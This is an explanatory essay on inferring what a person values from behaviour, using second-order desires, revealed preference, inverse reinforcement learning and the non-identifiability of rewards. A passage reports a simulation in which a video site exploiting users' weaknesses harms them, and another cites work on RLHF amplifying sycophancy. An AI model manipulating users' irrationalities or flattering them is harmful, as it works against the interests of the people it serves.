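# Inferring what an agent values from what it does, and telling wanting from wanting to want

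## The problem and the cases that define it

People constantly infer what others value from what they do. Economists infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases, and if a friend always orders fish, we assume he likes it. The inference gets much harder when someone has a desire he wishes he didn't have, because a single act can satisfy the desire and go against the wish.

Larry, a character in the blogger Alicorn's short 2009 essay *Wanting to Want*, is in that position. He is sexually attracted to Ted, his friend and next-door neighbour. He also grew up believing that homosexuality is gross and wrong, so the attraction repels him whenever he notices it, and he desperately wants not to have it. Someone who watches Larry turn down an evening with Ted cannot tell from the refusal whether he dislikes Ted's company or likes it so much that it makes him uncomfortable.

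Philosophers sort such desires by level. A first-order desire is for something other than a desire, such as a sandwich or an evening with Ted. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Larry's attraction is first-order, and his wish to lose it is second-order. Alicorn calls a second-order desire a "metawant", and some other writers call it a "meta-preference".

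### Alicorn's other cases

In the mildest case, a sleepy person wants to be alert and has a can of Mountain Dew, which contains caffeine, but hates Mountain Dew. Liking it would be convenient, so the person wants to want it. This wish is only a means to becoming alert, so a cup of coffee would end it.

Mimi is a heroin addict. She spends much of her time wanting heroin, but this upsets her, and she may go into rehab to stop wanting it.

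Olivia's trouble comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a superintelligence named Omega that has been right in all 100 of its observed predictions. Omega offers a person a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and the person may take both or only the opaque one. Omega has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The case for taking both is that the person's choice can no longer change the contents, so the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The case for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so leave with $1,000,000. Yudkowsky argues for taking only the opaque box, and Olivia agrees, but she is fairly sure that she would want both if the boxes were in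 front of her. She thinks this is irrational, and she wants to want only the opaque box.

Rachel, a character in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes from the philosopher James Joyce, faces much the same problem as Olivia. She takes the sure thousand and thinks she is right to. Joyce argues that she can still wish she were the type of person who refuses it, because that type ends up rich; she would be wishing for the other type's options without approving of the other type's choice. Yudkowsky disagrees, replying that nobody should envy a mere choice that they could simply make themselves. Olivia and Rachel both wish they were different, but only Olivia thinks badly of the desire she has. Philosophers dispute whether endorsing a desire, which usually means approving of it on reflection, is the same as having a second-order desire for it, and Rachel's case is a reason to doubt that it is.

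Yudkowsky's reply to Joyce would not help Mimi or Larry. Rachel can leave the thousand dollars on the table whatever she feels. Mimi could likewise refuse a particular dose, and Larry could turn down a particular evening, but they object to the craving and the attraction themselves, which refusing would not remove.

### Why Mimi and Larry pull in opposite directions

Mimi and Larry each want something and want not to want it. Yet Alicorn would not say that Mimi really just wants heroin, and most people would probably agree that her wish to be clean is closer to who she is. Alicorn expects the opposite reaction to Larry. He seems to be a gay man who picked up an alien wish from his upbringing, rather than a natural homophobe whose attractions are eroding his real personality.

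If the two cases have the same structure, something else must explain the difference between them. Harm is the obvious candidate, but it can't be the whole explanation. Heroin ruins most of the other things Mimi presumably cares about, while a relationship with Ted need not ruin anything. If a drug gave her heroin's pleasures without damaging her health or ambition, Mimi's wish to be rid of the craving would seem much less compelling. But in a town where people beat up gay men, Larry's attraction would put him in danger, and few readers would conclude that his true self must therefore be straight.

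The source of the objection doesn't distinguish the cases either. Larry's objection looks foreign to him because it came from his upbringing, but plenty of people also learned at home that heroin is bad, and nobody discounts their wish to avoid it for that reason.

The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests a different explanation in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024). He starts with Sandra, an addict who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self. In a second version, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin, but she wishes it would go away because her friends all use heroin and joining in would be the easiest way to belong. She is again rejecting one of her own first-order desires, but hardly anyone will say that the real Sandra is the one who wants to start using. Knobe concludes that people's judgments about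 her true self never depended on which desire she rejected. They think heroin is bad, and they see a person's true self in whatever draws her toward the good.

Knobe's post relies on thought experiments and a summary of earlier research, without figures of its own, so it does not establish how general the pattern is. The pattern does fit Mimi and Larry well. Readers who see nothing wrong with love between men side with Larry's attraction and against Mimi's craving, while Larry's parents would presumably side against both.

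The contrast between Mimi and Larry is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle these cases by the level of the desire alone. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made second-order desires central to his account of what a person is. In course notes on that account, a lecturer at Pomona College asks students to think of someone who would be more free if he acted on the very desires he wishes he didn't have. Larry is a good example. An observer who always sides with the second-order desire will help Mimi but, most readers would think, fail Larry, while one who always sides with the first-order desire will buy Mimi heroin. Even if we knew exactly what each person wants at each level, there would still be a separate dispute about which of two conflicting desires is the person's own.

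### Desire, belief and action

Desire is hard to define, even though it is easy to recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Nora will typically make herself a cup. If she can't, she feels the urge to, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps coming back to it, and thinks that tea would be a good idea. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to have a tendency to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about, and the other reactions are side effects. Someone can have this tendency without acting on it, so a woman who craves a mango but can't face going to the shop still wants one.

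Rival theories hold that desire is essentially a matter of pleasure, of things appearing good, of where attention goes, or of a kind of learning. Which theory is right affects what conduct can reveal about desire. On the action theory, conduct is evidence of what a desire consists in, while on the pleasure theory it is only a symptom. The philosopher Galen Strawson, who defends the pleasure theory, thinks there could be creatures with feelings but no tendency to act. Such creatures would have desires that no one could detect by watching them.

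A belief is a person's view of how things are. It is usually compared to a statement, which is true if it matches the world. A desire is more like an order, which is satisfied by changing the world to match it. Larry believes that homosexuality is wrong, and perhaps also that the neighbours notice who comes and goes. He desires an evening with Ted.

An action is something a person does on purpose, and beliefs and desires produce it together. Larry may stay at home because he doesn't want to see Ted, or because he wants to see Ted but believes that people would talk. Not everything a body does is an action in this sense. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will end in a double fault may find himself serving that way even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

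A policy is a complete description of what an agent does, or how likely it is to do it, in each situation it might face. "Says yes to Ted one time in five at home" is part of one. A policy doesn't include the agent's reasons. A utility function is an attempt to represent them by assigning numbers to outcomes according to how strongly the agent prefers them. Larry's might give 10 to an evening with Ted that nobody hears about, 4 to an evening alone, and 1 to an evening with Ted that the whole street gossips about. These numbers are an observer's summary of which outcomes Larry would choose over others, and he need not have them in his head. Outcomes can also include his own states of mind, so "living without this attraction" could have a number too. That is one way, though perhaps not a very faithful one, to write a second-order desire into a utility function.

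### Three questions about Larry

With these terms it is possible to keep apart three questions that everyday talk about what Larry "really wants" runs together.

Even saying what Larry wants takes some care, because a desire is for a definite state of affairs, and a phrase like "wants Ted" doesn't specify which one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora wants tea, which might mean she wants to drink a cup soon, drink one someday, or merely own one. Similarly, Larry might want sex with Ted, a life with him, or someone to have dinner with. All of these desires would lead him to accept some of the same invitations.

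Alicorn describes Larry as wanting not to have the attraction, but this leaves open why. The wish may be a means to an end, as with the fizzy drink, if Larry wants to lose the attraction so that he can keep his family's good opinion. He may instead see being free of such desires as part of being a good man, rather than as a means to it, or he may want that freedom for its own sake. If the wish is a means to his family's approval, a more tolerant family would remove the reason for it. In the other two cases, a more tolerant family might leave the wish unchanged.

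Extrapolation means working out what Larry would want if he knew more and had thought it through. The answer depends on which improvements we assume. If he came to believe that homosexuality is not wrong, his wish to be straight might disappear while his attraction to men stayed the same. The wish might also survive for other reasons, for instance if he lived somewhere with very few gay men and was tired of being alone. If he only had more time to think, with the same religion and upbringing, the wish might well grow stronger.

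For most desires, the three answers agree, so nobody needs to tell them apart. For example, a man who doesn't want heroin is usually glad that he doesn't, and would be even gladder if he learned more about it. In Larry's case, all three answers may differ.

### What an observer might see

Suppose that an observer knows only what Larry does, not what he thinks. The following record is invented and does not come from Alicorn. At home, Larry accepts 2 of Ted's 10 invitations to spend an evening together. In a city where nobody but Ted knows him, he accepts 7 of 10. He also pays for a programme that promises to remove the attraction, though the example does not imply that such programmes work.

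It would be natural to conclude that Larry wants Ted's company more in the city, but rates of acting do not translate directly into strength of desire. A parent may do more for a child when wide awake than when half asleep, and want the child's welfare just as much at both times. The record also contains no beliefs, and a good many of the available readings differ mainly in what they take Larry to believe. They include these:

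- Larry wants Ted equally in both places. At home an evening with him could cost Larry his reputation, and in the city it costs nothing. The programme is one more way of staying out of trouble.
- Larry sincerely wants to lose the attraction. His refusals at home express that wish, the evenings in the city are lapses, and the programme is what he chooses when he is thinking clearly.
- Above all, Larry wants to do the right thing. He believes that the attraction is wrong, so he tries to get rid of it, and he would stop trying if he changed his mind about that.
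- The payment is for show. His parents insisted, or he wants to be able to say that he tried, and he has no wish to change at all.
- Larry has two first-order desires that collide: he is drawn to Ted, and the thought of sex with a man disgusts him. Home brings out the disgust. He pays to end the conflict, and would have paid as readily for a programme that promised to remove the disgust.
- Ted is beside the point. Larry is busy at home and lonely in a strange city, where he would have dinner with almost anyone. The attraction he is paying to lose may be to somebody else.
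- The gap between 2 and 7 is partly or wholly luck. Someone who dealt out nine acceptances at random among twenty invitations, ten for each place, would get a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, about 7 times in 100.

Several of these could be true at once. Larry might fear the gossip, believe the attraction is wrong, and have been lonely that week.

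## How a utility function is inferred from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without relying on what they feel. If a shopper buys tea when she could have bought coffee for the same price, she reveals a preference for tea over coffee.

This only works if her choices are consistent. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who has revealed a preference for tea over coffee never reveals the opposite. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to longer cycles. Suppose she takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. No two of these choices contradict each other, but no utility function fits all three, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee than cocoa, and cocoa than tea. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that cycles are the only obstacle. His theorem, as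 stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that a set of purchases fits a consumer who maximises a continuous utility function and always likes having more if and only if the set contains no cycle with a strict preference in it.

The numbers inferred this way only rank the options. If 3, 2 and 1 fit the shopper's choices of tea, coffee and cocoa, then so do 100, 2 and 1, and nobody can tell from her purchases how much more she likes tea than the other drinks.

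Larry's record fails Samuelson's test because at home he accepted Ted's invitation twice and refused it eight times. We could make his choices count as consistent by treating each invitation as a different option, since Tuesday's dinner isn't Friday's, but then no two choices could conflict and every record would pass. It seems better to treat his choices as partly random.

### From purchases to sequences of actions

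People also do many things only for what they lead to. Larry may dislike trains and still buy a ticket to the city. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program starts with a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions, and learns by trial and error a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their observer knows which states an agent can be in, which actions it can take in them, and where each action is likely to lead. The observer sees the agent's policy, or a sample of its behaviour, and must find a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal.

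A reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour when circumstances change. If the railway line closes, we might predict what Larry does next from knowing that he travels to see Ted, but not from a list of his train journeys. Inferring reward functions can also work well at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

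Ng and Russell saw that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. They proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, later researchers objected that this assumes the agent's behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives, when real behaviour is noisy and often suboptimal.

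### The noisy-choice model

Most current methods therefore assume that people tend to pick the better option without always doing so. For a choice between accepting and declining, the usual formula is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·D))

Here D is the utility of accepting minus the utility of declining, and b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If D is zero, the chance of accepting is one half. With b = 1, it is 73 per cent when D is 1 and 88 per cent when D is 2. With b = 3, it is 95 per cent when D is 1. At b = 0 the person accepts or declines with equal probability, and when b is large the person picks the better option nearly every time.

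There are two accounts of where the noise comes from. In the economists' version, which goes back to Daniel McFadden's work in 1973, Larry always picks the better option, but the observer cannot see everything that matters to him, such as how tired he is that evening. If these hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, Larry's choices will fit the formula above exactly. In the other version, Larry makes mistakes. Both versions lead to the same formula, whose general form psychologists and economists know as the Luce-Shepard choice rule (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*). They differ in how they explain Larry's two evenings with Ted at home. In the first version he had good reasons that nobody else saw, and in the second those evenings were lapses.

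Noise in a man's choices helps the observer infer how strong his preferences are. A man who always took the better option would accept every invitation, whether he liked Ted's company slightly or enormously. With noisy choices and b = 1, he accepts 52 per cent of the time when D is 0.1 and 99 per cent of the time when D is 5, so the observer can use his rate of acceptance to estimate how strongly he prefers an option, and not just which option he ranks higher.

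The formula goes from D to choices, while the observer has the choices and wants D. Bayes' rule reverses the direction. The observer lists possible values of D and gives each a prior probability, meaning how plausible it seemed before any evidence. The observer then multiplies each prior by the chance of the actual choices if that value were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that the observer starts with only four possible values for Larry at home, all equally likely, and then sees two acceptances in ten:

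| D at home | Chance of accepting one invitation | Chance of exactly 2 in 10 | Probability after seeing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| −1 | 27% | 27% | 49% |
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.07% | 0.1% |

The observer is now fairly sure that Larry would, on balance, rather decline at home, but much less sure by how much.

### Larry's record in numbers

If the observer starts by treating every possible value of D as equally likely, the most probable value after seeing Larry's choices is the one that predicts the observed rate exactly. With b = 1, this is D = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of invitations that Larry accepted and ln is the natural logarithm. At home, ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. In the city, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The difference, before rounding, is 2.23. If the two places differ only in the risk that people find out, then fear of exposure lowers the value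 of an evening with Ted by 2.23.

Setting b = 1 only fixes the unit. The observed choices determine b times D, so b = 2 would halve every figure without changing how they compare. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about reward functions in general, that an observer who assumes the wrong level of noise gets a rescaled reward. The rescaling is harmless only if b is the same at home and in the city. If Larry chooses more carefully at home, with b = 2 there and b = 1 in the city, the home figure becomes −0.69 and the inferred fear shrinks to 1.54.

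The assumption that nothing else differs is also strong. If Larry is lonely in the city or busy at home, the 2.23 attributed to fear also includes the effect of his loneliness or busyness.

Ten choices in each place are very little data. If Larry had accepted one more invitation at home (three in ten) and one fewer in the city (six in ten), the estimate of fear would be 1.25 instead of 2.23. A standard 95 per cent interval for D runs from about −3.7 to 0.2 at home and from about −0.6 to 2.6 in the city, so the two overlap. If he had refused all ten invitations at home, the formula would give a D of minus infinity there. An observer with a sensible prior would get a finite estimate, but it would depend heavily on the prior.

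More invitations would narrow these ranges, but they would not show what D is made of. Suppose that Larry's attraction to Ted counts in favour of an evening together, while an inner aversion to being with a man counts against it. In the city, where fear plays no part, D is the attraction minus the aversion. An attraction of 3 with an aversion of 2.15 gives 0.85, and so does an attraction of 0.85 with no aversion at all. Add the same fear to both, and they predict the same behaviour at home too. The first Larry is badly torn and the second is mildly fond of Ted and afraid of gossip, yet after a million invitations they would still look identical. (There are formal impossibility results that make the problem much more general.)

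The subtraction also doesn't show what kind of aversion Larry has. He might feel disgust at the thought of sex with a man, which is a first-order reaction, or unhappiness at giving in to a desire he wishes he didn't have, which would involve a second-order one. Either could lower the value of the evening by 2.15. The payment for the programme is just as ambiguous, since Larry may have paid to change himself or only to satisfy his parents.

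### Mistakes that all go one way

Random noise sometimes favours one option and sometimes the other, but many human failings push in a single direction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes the person's mistakes are random will conclude that the person values smoking. That observer may still predict the person's smoking very well, so good predictions wouldn't reveal the error.

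Evans and colleagues built a model that infers preferences together with false beliefs and impatience. They modeled impatience as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55. Seen from 30 days earlier, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44. So the person plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the day comes.

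In one example, imaginary agents walk around a small map looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in there instead. She didn't foresee that she would give in once the doughnuts were close. Beth has the same tastes but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The inference model is given only the path. It starts with a wide range of possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and how noisy their choices are, and it updates by Bayes' rule. From Alice's path it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case she must value the café more than the doughnuts, though not so much more that she could have walked past them. If Beth's detour also leads towards a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted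 noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people each judged one of the two paths after seeing earlier trips in which the walker favoured the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people saw no earlier trips and could not assume that the walker knew which shops were open. They wrote their own explanations, which involved false beliefs or simply liking one shop more often than temptation. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation.

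The third experiment showed 50 people three trips by one walker, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Of these people, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for the doughnut shop and could account for the café trip only as noise.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. The closeness of the two figures means little, because the 54 per cent is a share of people and the 0.59 is a degree of confidence. The human figure also had a reported margin of error of 7 points, which includes an even split. The walker was hypothetical, so the judges' answers could not be checked against a real person's tastes, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human opinion. The experiments do show that many people do not equate what someone chooses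 most often with what that person values most.

### Whether temptation is the same as wanting not to want

A wish to be rid of a desire can look like just a preference that changes as the choice gets closer. Mimi, the heroin addict, is a little like Beth. On a calm morning she prefers to stay clean that evening, by night she prefers to take the dose, and she enters rehab because she expects this change.

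Beth wants to have lunch at the café and doughnuts tempt her away from it, but she needn't object to liking them. If the doughnut shop closed for the day, she would have no further complaint, even if she craved doughnuts throughout lunch. Mimi objects to the craving itself, so she would still have a complaint if every dealer in town disappeared. Both women have a reason to avoid temptation, so an observer couldn't tell them apart just by studying which menus of options they choose for themselves.

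A person can wish not to have a desire without being inconsistent over time. Larry might decline every invitation a week ahead, decline it again at the door, and still hate being attracted to Ted. Someone who always plans to get up at six and never does is inconsistent every morning, but he may have no opinion about his desire for sleep.

The model also assumes that the preference that counts is the one unaffected by momentary impulses. Suppose that Larry resolves on Monday to stay away from Ted but goes to see him on Friday. The lunch model would treat Ted as a temptation, like the doughnut shop, and conclude that Larry really prefers to stay at home. If Larry instead looks forward to Friday all week but loses his nerve at Ted's door, the model would conclude that he really prefers to see Ted. Most people would accept that Mimi's earlier resolution shows what she really prefers, but most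 readers would suspect that Larry's came from his upbringing. Hyperbolic discounting describes the change of mind in both cases, but it gives no reason to trust Larry's preference on Monday over his preference on Friday.

### When the observer has the wrong model of the person

An observer who wants to allow for biases has to know which biases people have. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much getting this wrong harms the inference. Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the researchers simulated people and chose their reward functions. Each simulated person had a planner, a process that turns a reward function into a policy, and most planners had a bias such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or loss aversion.

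One set of tests used 64 possible reward functions. An observer who ignored the person's behaviour would give each a probability of 1 in 64. An observer who watched a biased person but assumed ordinary noisy rationality could do worse than that. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes good foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as valuable as the distant one.

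They also found that a bias can help an observer who knows about it. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him and merged normally otherwise, which gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the right reward function. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

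These results come from simulations, mostly of very small worlds. The helpful ones depend on an observer who roughly knows what is wrong with the person, which is much of what we would like to find out about Larry. Knox and colleagues provide some evidence from real people, who compared pairs of short clips from a simple game. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward, but Knox and colleagues assumed that they prefer the one that departs less from the best possible play. Their assumption predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions learned from it led to behaviour more in line with what people wanted.

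A model of a person can fit the data well and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a standard noisy-choice model can account for any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, by assigning suitable rewards. If the person doesn't choose the way the model assumes, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust add that reward functions which fit today's behaviour equally well can make different predictions when circumstances change.

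The mismatch can have many causes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers decisions, such as a doctor's, that look poor because the records omit something the doctor saw. Larry's refusals might look less strange to someone who knew that his parents were staying that week. Conversely, the person may overlook something the observer can see. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with drivers whose attention is limited. An observer who assumes full attention has to explain a drive across an ice patch as noise or as a liking for ice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even the noisy-choice model assumes people know exactly what each action is worth to them. Larry, for example, may still be finding out whether he enjoys evenings with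 Ted.

If the model of how people choose is wrong, two ways of inferring utility from the same choices can lead to different conclusions about which options people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four possible answers to a question, a, b, c and d. If an observer turns each comparison of a or b with c or d into a utility difference, as with Larry's record, the average difference favours a and b, because one comparison is very lopsided. But the noisy-choice model that best fits all the choices gives a and b the lower average reward. The choices run in a circle, with people picking b over d 98 per cent of the time, d over c 94 per cent, and c over b 64 per cent. No utility function can produce that pattern, for much the same reason that none fits the shopper with her tea, coffee and cocoa.

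Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends watching people on tasks where their rewards are already known, to learn how behaviour relates to reward. This is practical for tasks with an agreed goal, but we don't already know what Larry wants on any of his evenings.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead let b vary from one choice to the next. A language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, and the method lowers b for the suspect choices so that they count for less. In their tests, this made the final system less prone to biased answers, even when most of its training examples favoured them. But they worked with questions that have a correct or least biased answer. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which most people judge that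 a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. To use the method on Larry, someone would first have to decide whether his evenings at home or his evenings with Ted are the mistakes.

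## Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent wants

More evidence would settle some questions about Larry, and others make no practical difference. But however long an observer watches him, they can't be sure which of his evenings were mistakes, or even whether he wants to see Ted at all.

### Ambiguity that does little harm

If we rescaled all of Larry's utilities, or added 3 to each, an assistant planning his week would still make the same plan. When people take several actions in a row, we can also add points that cancel out. If Larry gains 5 points for boarding the train to the city and loses 5 for getting off, each journey is worth the same as before (leaving aside any discount for delay).

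Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function each kind of evidence cannot detect. They call a reward function partially identifiable if even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of possible functions. If every function in the set leads to the same decision, the observer can use any of them.

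Two accounts of what an agent values can predict the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. Suppose that half of Larry's evenings with Ted at home lead to gossip. The observer's estimate for an evening at home, D = −1.39, is then an average over two outcomes. Compared with staying in, an evening may be worth 0 to Larry if nobody hears of it and −2.77 if the whole street does. Or it may be worth −1.39 either way, because he doesn't care about gossip. Both accounts predict the same behaviour at home. In the city, where nobody gossips, the first predicts that he will accept half of Ted's invitations and the second that he will accept a fifth. He accepts seven out of ten, which is far more likely on the first account, so observing him in a second place helps to distinguish the two.

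Without the city, the observer would have had no way to choose. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on where an action leads, reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give an action any value wherever the new environment works differently.

These proofs assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices, for instance through the noisy-choice formula with a known b. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely fit such a rule exactly.

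### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They model an agent's policy as the product of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which contains all the agent's biases and lapses. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both. A planner and reward function are compatible with the evidence if together they produce the policy that the observer sees.

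The paper assumes an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, according to its first theorem, every possible reward function can be paired with some planner to produce the observed policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives.

Three of the compatible pairs show how far apart the answers can be:

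- The reward function gives 1 to whatever Larry does in each situation and 0 to anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account Larry is fully rational and has never made a mistake.
- The reward function gives −1 to whatever Larry does and 0 to anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Everything Larry does is the worst thing he could have done.
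- The reward function gives 0 to everything, and the planner produces Larry's policy regardless. He wants nothing, and acts from something like habit.

The second pair is an implausible account of Larry, but the same reversal works on realistic pairs. Write p for a planner, R for a reward function and p(R) for the policy they produce together. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So whatever Larry wants, an account in which he wants the exact opposite fits his behaviour as well as the true one.

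### What the wrong pair costs

Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to measure the damage an assistant does when it acts for Larry on the wrong reward function. Regret is the value Larry would have got from the best policy minus the value he gets from the assistant's policy. They draw on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment. Every reward function is compatible with Larry's behaviour, so watching him cannot rule out that this one is his.

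A single invitation shows where the half comes from. Suppose the assistant must answer Ted, and each answer is worth between −1 and 1 to Larry. The worst possible mistake leaves Larry 2 worse off than the better answer would. An assistant that always accepts or always declines risks that full loss. Tossing a coin halves the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a less abstract case. Each day a website picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, aiming for the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video, such as genre and storyline, appeal to the user's preferences, and five others, such as cliffhangers, work on the user's weaknesses. A close match on either set makes the user more likely to finish. Averaged over 150 simulated users, people finished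 about 77 per cent of the videos chosen by a site that knew everything about its user, and about 46 per cent of those chosen by a site that always picked the video its user would most enjoy. The users benefited only from videos that matched their preferences. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, the first site gave them about −2.4 and the second about +3.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. In their model, one set of features represents users' preferences and another represents their irrationalities. Both sets affect what users watch in exactly the same way, so nobody could tell from the viewing records which set was which. Gorman and Armstrong could calculate the users' losses only because they had decided in advance which set represented preferences.

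### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle does not rule out contrived pairs, such as the one in which Larry always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, called its Kolmogorov complexity, and the contrived pairs are very simple by this measure.

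One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any compatible pair, including the one that correctly describes Larry, into his policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three odd pairs above; for the first, it is roughly "reward whatever the policy does". So a program for an odd pair never needs to be much longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. Reversing the true pair adds only two minus signs, so we cannot use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what Larry wants from its opposite.

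The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which these instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true description of Larry is the single character 0 and every rival is very long, but they would have to know the true description first. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that measures that count a program's running time would not remove the problem.

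They also conjecture that any description of a person we would find reasonable is more complex than the odd pairs, so a preference for simplicity would count against such a description. They support this by pointing out how much detail it needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's planner would have to get the sizes of such effects right. Observers also disagree about what counts as rational, and an earlier study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A description of Larry would therefore include its writer's choices about what counts as rational. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain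 more information than their behaviour.

The conjecture could be false. The shortest program for Larry's conduct might work through his actual desires and biases, which would make the true pair about as simple as the odd ones. But the reversed pair would also be about as simple, so we still couldn't identify the true pair by its simplicity.

The same reasoning does not undermine physics, even though the history of the world can also be split into laws and starting conditions in many ways, some of them silly. Every split that fits the whole history gives a physicist the same date for an eclipse. But an assistant who wants to help Larry has to act on the reward function alone, and the pairs that fit his behaviour have very different reward functions.

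### Larry's two acceptances in ten

Larry's record at home fixes only the product of b and D, at −1.39. All three of these accounts give that product, so all three predict that he accepts 20 per cent of the time:

| Reliability b | D at home | What the account claims about Larry | What he would want an assistant to tell Ted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.39 | He would rather stay in, and he usually does what he prefers | No |
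| 0.5 | −2.77 | He wants to stay in twice as much, but is half as reliable at acting on it | No |
| −1 | +1.39 | He would rather go, and he usually does the opposite of what he prefers | Yes |

The first two accounts give the same answer to an invitation, though the difference between them would matter if the assistant had to weigh Larry's wishes against Ted's. The third account reverses the answer. Researchers normally rule it out by assuming that b is positive, but they make this assumption about Larry's planner without having inferred it from his choices.

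If b is −1 everywhere, the third account becomes very strange. D would then be −0.85 in the city, where Larry accepted 7 of 10 invitations, so he would want to see Ted only at home, where he mostly refuses. But b might be −1 at home and 1 in the city. D is then +1.39 at home and +0.85 in the city, so Larry wants Ted's company in both places, but his upbringing makes him act against his wishes when he is near his family. This account is quite believable, and it fits all twenty answers exactly as well as one in which Larry chooses reliably and would rather stay in when he is at home. The two would still fit equally well after a million more answers.

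Larry's planner might also work independently of what he wants. He would then accept one invitation in five whatever the value of D, so the record would contain no information about D.

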